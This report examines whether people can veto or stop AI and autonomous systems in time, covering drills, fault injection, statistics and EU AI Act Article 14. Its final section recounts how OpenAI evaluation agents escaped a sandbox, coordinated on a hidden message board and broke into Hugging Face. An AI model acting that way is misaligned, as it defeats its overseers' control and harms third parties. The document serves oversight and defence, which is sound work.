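The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every use of force. The 2023 version also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time frame and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

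The directive limits how long a weapon may act on an old order, but sets no minimum time for anyone to think. Santoro considers its flexible wording compatible with control by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that an operator who skims a recommendation could satisfy the wording.

No treaty fills the gap. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Every decision needed consensus, and some countries had refused the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work should settle which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate.

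Most countries had wanted binding rules, but the agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. In *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council three days after the agreement, Mirjana Spoljaric said that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of war beyond human control.

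### Time to build and time to check

People can also fall behind over months, when a company develops new AI systems faster than anyone can examine them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every laboratory publish two figures for each new generation of its most advanced systems:

- **Time to build:** from the start of training until the system is ready for release.
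- **Time to check:** how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it fixed beforehand. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

They chose "check" over "understand" because a review can end, while understanding may not.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every three months and its one review team needs four months for each. The team starts on the first model in month 3 and finishes in month 7, a month after the second model was ready. It finishes the sixth model in month 27, when the ninth is ready. More teams would clear the backlog, but each review would still take four months, so a newer model would always be ready before the review of the last one was finished.

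Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the backlog of incidents, uncertainties and new abilities that nobody has properly assessed before the next model goes into training or use. They treat the comparison between review time and training time only as a warning sign. A review that takes longer than training is not dangerous in itself, and an excellent quick review is better than a slow one that misses the main problem. Each laboratory should therefore also publish, in advance, what it must complete before it takes the next important step.

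They illustrate the delay with an incident at OpenAI. In May 2026 engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from agents under evaluation. Although they had full access, they did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July, about two months later. If the point of no return had come in June, they would have responded too late despite noticing the first sign in time. A single incident is not enough to establish how long checking usually takes.

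A laboratory could make its figures look better by starting the first clock late, or by narrowing the review until it is easy to finish. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and the original records. Until there is one, a laboratory can publish its own figures along with its definitions. Doing so would not require it to slow down or reveal what its models can do, so it could publish before other laboratories do with little disadvantage. A binding rule to wait for the review is harder to adopt alone, because a laboratory that obeyed it would fall behind the others. The paper therefore leaves that step to a contract among laboratories and, later, to law.

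## Testing whether a veto works in time

A company's plan to give staff 33 minutes to respond, as in the payments example, doesn't show whether they respond in that time. An assessor, who may work for a regulator, a customer or the company itself, needs measurements from actual attempts.

### What an assessor should ask for

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop, as a median and as 95th and 99th percentiles | Time each case from the first usable sign until the action has halted | The company may leave out cases where nobody responded |
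| Share of vetoes in time | Divide the vetoes that took effect before the point of no return by all vetoes | It ignores bad decisions that nobody vetoed |
| Catch rate | Plant known bad decisions and count how many the reviewers veto | A reviewer who vetoes everything catches them all |
| Record of stops | List every real or practice stop, with its times and whatever kept running | An empty list may mean that nobody needed to stop the system or that nobody dared |

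Leaving out the cases where nobody responded can change the result a lot. Suppose a company tries 100 stops. Ninety take less than half an hour, four take an hour, and in six nobody responds. If the company drops those six, its 95th percentile time is under half an hour, but if it keeps them, the 95th percentile is a case where nobody responded.

The assessor also has to read the measures together. Suppose the company plants 200 bad payments, and reviewers veto 160 of them, 144 in time. The company can truthfully report that reviewers caught 80 percent of the bad payments and that 90 percent of those vetoes were in time, but reviewers stopped only 72 percent of the bad payments. The assessor should also ask how many good payments the same reviewers vetoed.

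A list of names and dates is a weak record of oversight. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, distinguishes recording that oversight happened from showing what it involved for a particular decision. If a clinician overrode an AI's recommendation six months ago, the hospital should be able to show what the clinician saw, how confident the AI was and which version of the model was running. For a veto, the record should also show how many minutes were left to intervene. For a stop, it should show who allowed the system to restart and what had changed by then.

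### Unannounced drills

In a drill, the company plants a bad decision and times the response. A payments company could do it like this:

1. Write down the harm, its point of no return and what will count as a pass, so that nobody can adjust the target afterwards.
2. Pick a time at random from all the hours when the agent works, including nights, weekends and the busiest part of the month. Tell only the few people who keep the drill safe.
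3. Plant a bad payment, for example to an invented supplier, that the payment software will block at the last moment in any case.
4. Record when each step of the response ends, from detection to halting. Take the times from logs that the agent can't edit.
5. Wait until the payment has halted or the point of no return has passed, then look for anything the veto missed, such as a second attempt by another route.
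6. Count the result, even if nobody answered. Tell the reviewers, clean up, and work on the slowest step.

Reviewers who know when a drill is coming will keep their phones close, so announced drills give faster response times than real alerts would. Staff should still know that drills take place, and the organiser needs a way to call one off if a real alert arrives. If most of the alerts reviewers get are drills, they may assume the next one is too, so a company that runs many drills should spread them over many reviewers.

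Drills of a full stop are more disruptive because they interrupt good work. The company can practise first on a copy of the system, then on the live system in a quiet hour, and finally at random times. Live drills are needed because the copy may lack the scheduled jobs and remote sessions that a stop has to reach.

### Breaking the safeguards on purpose

An ordinary drill tests the response when the monitor, the telephones and the stop command all work. In fault injection, testers disable one of these on purpose and run the same drill. They first write down what should happen without it and make sure they can restore it quickly. Once the system copes with single faults, they can try two at once.

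| Fault | Part of the response it tests | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the monitor | Detection | Another program notices the silence and pauses the agent |
| Turn off the reviewer's phone | Notification | The alert goes to a second reviewer within a set time |
| Remove the tool that reviewers use to study a case | Understanding | They have another tool, or hold the action |
| Make the manager unreachable | Decision | The reviewer can stop the system alone |
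| Block the stop command | Transmission | A second route works, such as a call to the bank |
| Let one sub-agent ignore the command | Halting | The software reports it, and the bank refuses its payments |

In July 2026, an intruder attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to study the intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack commands. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A fault injection test could have revealed before the attack that the filters would block such requests.

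### How many drills are enough

Suppose a company runs *n* independent drills and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for *n* above 30, so that they wouldn't assume a complication was impossible because they had never seen it.

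| Drills without a failure | Upper limit by the rule | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes about 300 drills without a failure, or nearly six years at one a week. With one failure it takes about 470 drills, and with two about 630. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 drills without a failure. A 1 percent failure rate may also be too high. A company that needs 20 real vetoes a year would have an 18 percent chance of at least one failing in a given year.

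The same arithmetic applies to percentiles. With 59 drills, a company can be 95 percent confident that its slowest time is at least as long as the true 95th percentile. With 20 drills, there is a 36 percent chance that even the slowest time is below that percentile. An assessor who is given a 95th percentile time should ask how many drills it came from.

The drills also have to be independent. If ten reviewers do 30 drills each, and failures depend entirely on who is on duty, the 300 drills amount to only ten independent tests. Even if all ten reviewers succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Similarly, 300 drills on weekday afternoons provide little evidence about how reviewers would respond on Sunday mornings.

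Companies can save effort by testing software and people separately. Software can send and carry out 3,000 stop commands overnight, and if none fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Sixty drills without a failure give a limit of about 5 percent for the people. Adding the two gives a limit of 5.1 percent for the whole response, but the confidence drops to at least 90 percent because either limit could be wrong. Nearly all of the 5.1 percent comes from the people, so more software tests would barely lower it.

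### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires these systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider builds them in or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) puts them in place.

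Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column below contains a suggested test for each ability. These tests are not part of the law.

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | How many injected faults they notice, and how soon |
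| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Their catch rate when the AI is wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | How often they explain test outputs correctly |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The share of vetoes that take effect in time |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | The time from command to halt, and what kept running |

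Point (a) concerns the system in general, and nothing in the list requires a person to learn of a particular decision before the system carries it out. Point (d) comes closest to a veto, but "reverse" also covers later correction, so a company might argue that refunding a customer a week later is enough. Point (e) is a stop, and it requires the system to end in a safe state, which many stop buttons don't ensure.

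Article 14 sets no time limit for human overrides. One figure could hardly suit both exam grading and medical devices, whereas the UN regulation on automated lane keeping could specify 10 seconds because it covers a single task. A lawyer could reasonably argue that Article 14 implicitly requires overrides to work in time, because people can't "effectively" oversee a system if their override always arrives too late. But this reading leaves each provider to choose the figure, so the assessor should ask the provider for its figure and the drills it is based on.

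Article 14 also sets no general default for when the human doesn't respond. Only paragraph 5 specifies one, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the default is not to act. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

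Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that anyone can verify such a standard. Article 14 requires people who can override the system, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that until late 2027 contracts will have to settle whether the human safeguard is real, if anything does. Bauer is right that following procedure doesn't prove ability, but planted errors and timed stops do measure it, at least under drill conditions. They can't show that the same people will be as alert in two years, so the company has to repeat the tests.

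### When Article 14 applies

The Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and education, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

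| High-risk system | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, and never significantly changes its design, may therefore never have to comply. The European Union also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the change, the Commission must write the same high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. The Commission is also responsible for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which could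 cover time in more detail.

In December 2026, no company has a legal duty under Article 14 to show that its staff can stop an AI system. Once the duty applies, it will cover only high-risk systems in use. The clearest recent failure to stop an AI system happened during an internal test of a model that its developer never meant to release.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were working on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The incident was an unplanned test of every part of OpenAI's response. The following dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

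| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's response missed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Notification |
| 27 June | Staff investigated an alert and judged that they didn't need to stop the test | Understanding and decision |
| 5–7 July | Staff took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed testing | Understanding, before the restart |
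| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Detection |
| 19 July | An alert led staff to stop the test five and a half hours later | Every step, for Hugging Face, because the harm was done |
| 20–29 July | Staff shut down what was left | Halting |

From May, the agents left each other messages on the service that supplied their software packages. A team at OpenAI noticed this message board and the unauthorised internet access around 26 May. But in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

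On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Detection and notification had worked this time, and two weeks remained before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

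That decision was harder to criticise at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so a monitor will raise many false alarms about them. But these agents had gone beyond the task, and pausing the run would have done little more than delay the test result. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI halted the activity a week later and then let it resume. Heavy use by the agents crashed the package service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and by 6 July they had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Staff resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before they understood what the agents had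 been doing. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

Agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, after about 76 hours on the internet. OpenAI later took five and a half hours to go from an alert to a stop. The 76 hours were long enough for a response at that speed, but no alert set one off.

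The daily totals that Hugging Face recovered add up to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, or about 160 an hour (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). At 3 minutes each, one person would need eight hours to review an hour's actions, so nobody could have vetoed them one by one, and the useful intervention was to stop the whole test.

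Hugging Face ended the attack itself by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got in. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. OpenAI has not published how much of that time responders spent understanding the alert and how much they spent deciding what to do. The alert came just after 5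 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, which is a good reason to hold weekend drills.

Stopping the models took much longer than five and a half hours. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

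OpenAI is the only source for this account of the alerts and decisions. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. They identified 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Staff who thought only one run was misbehaving would have misjudged what they needed to stop.

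The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join in. OpenAI could therefore have monitored long runs on unsolved tasks more closely, without having to predict any particular action.

### What OpenAI changed

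Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

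Under the new rule, the test would pause unless somebody showed that it was safe to continue. On 27 June it continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation, instead of letting it continue, if nobody responds to the page. If both half-hours run out, agents working at 160 actions an hour take about 160 more actions before anyone has to pause them, and halting begins only then. That delay is acceptable with a day's warning, but not with ten minutes'.

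To address the remaining gaps, OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. It is also setting out who may pause an activity, who approves its restart, and which behaviour must be reported to senior staff. It is adding regular automated tests of whether its controls work.

OpenAI makes several claims about what its safeguards would have done:

- The monitoring it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
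- In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer in its programming tool Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The filters on its public models would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe.

The claim about filters is the least useful for a veto. Agents in ExploitGym have to attack software, so a filter that flags this high-risk work may flag agents that stay within the rules as well as those that break out. OpenAI had turned such filters off to run the test. The automatic reviewer is more relevant because it looks at individual actions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it or the new monitoring raises false alarms on ordinary runs.

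A warning more than a day ahead would easily cover the five and a half hours that staff needed on 19 July, but after the alert of 27 June staff had two weeks and decided not to stop. OpenAI's replay tests whether software would have raised an alarm on an incident whose outcome is known, not whether the people paged would have understood the alarm and acted on it. Even if the replay had covered the whole response, one success in one trial would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

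OpenAI could get better evidence from its own evaluations. It could plant harmless copies of the June warning signs in a running test, at a random hour and without warning, and measure how long the people on call take to pause every agent involved. Sixty such drills without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to about 5 percent.
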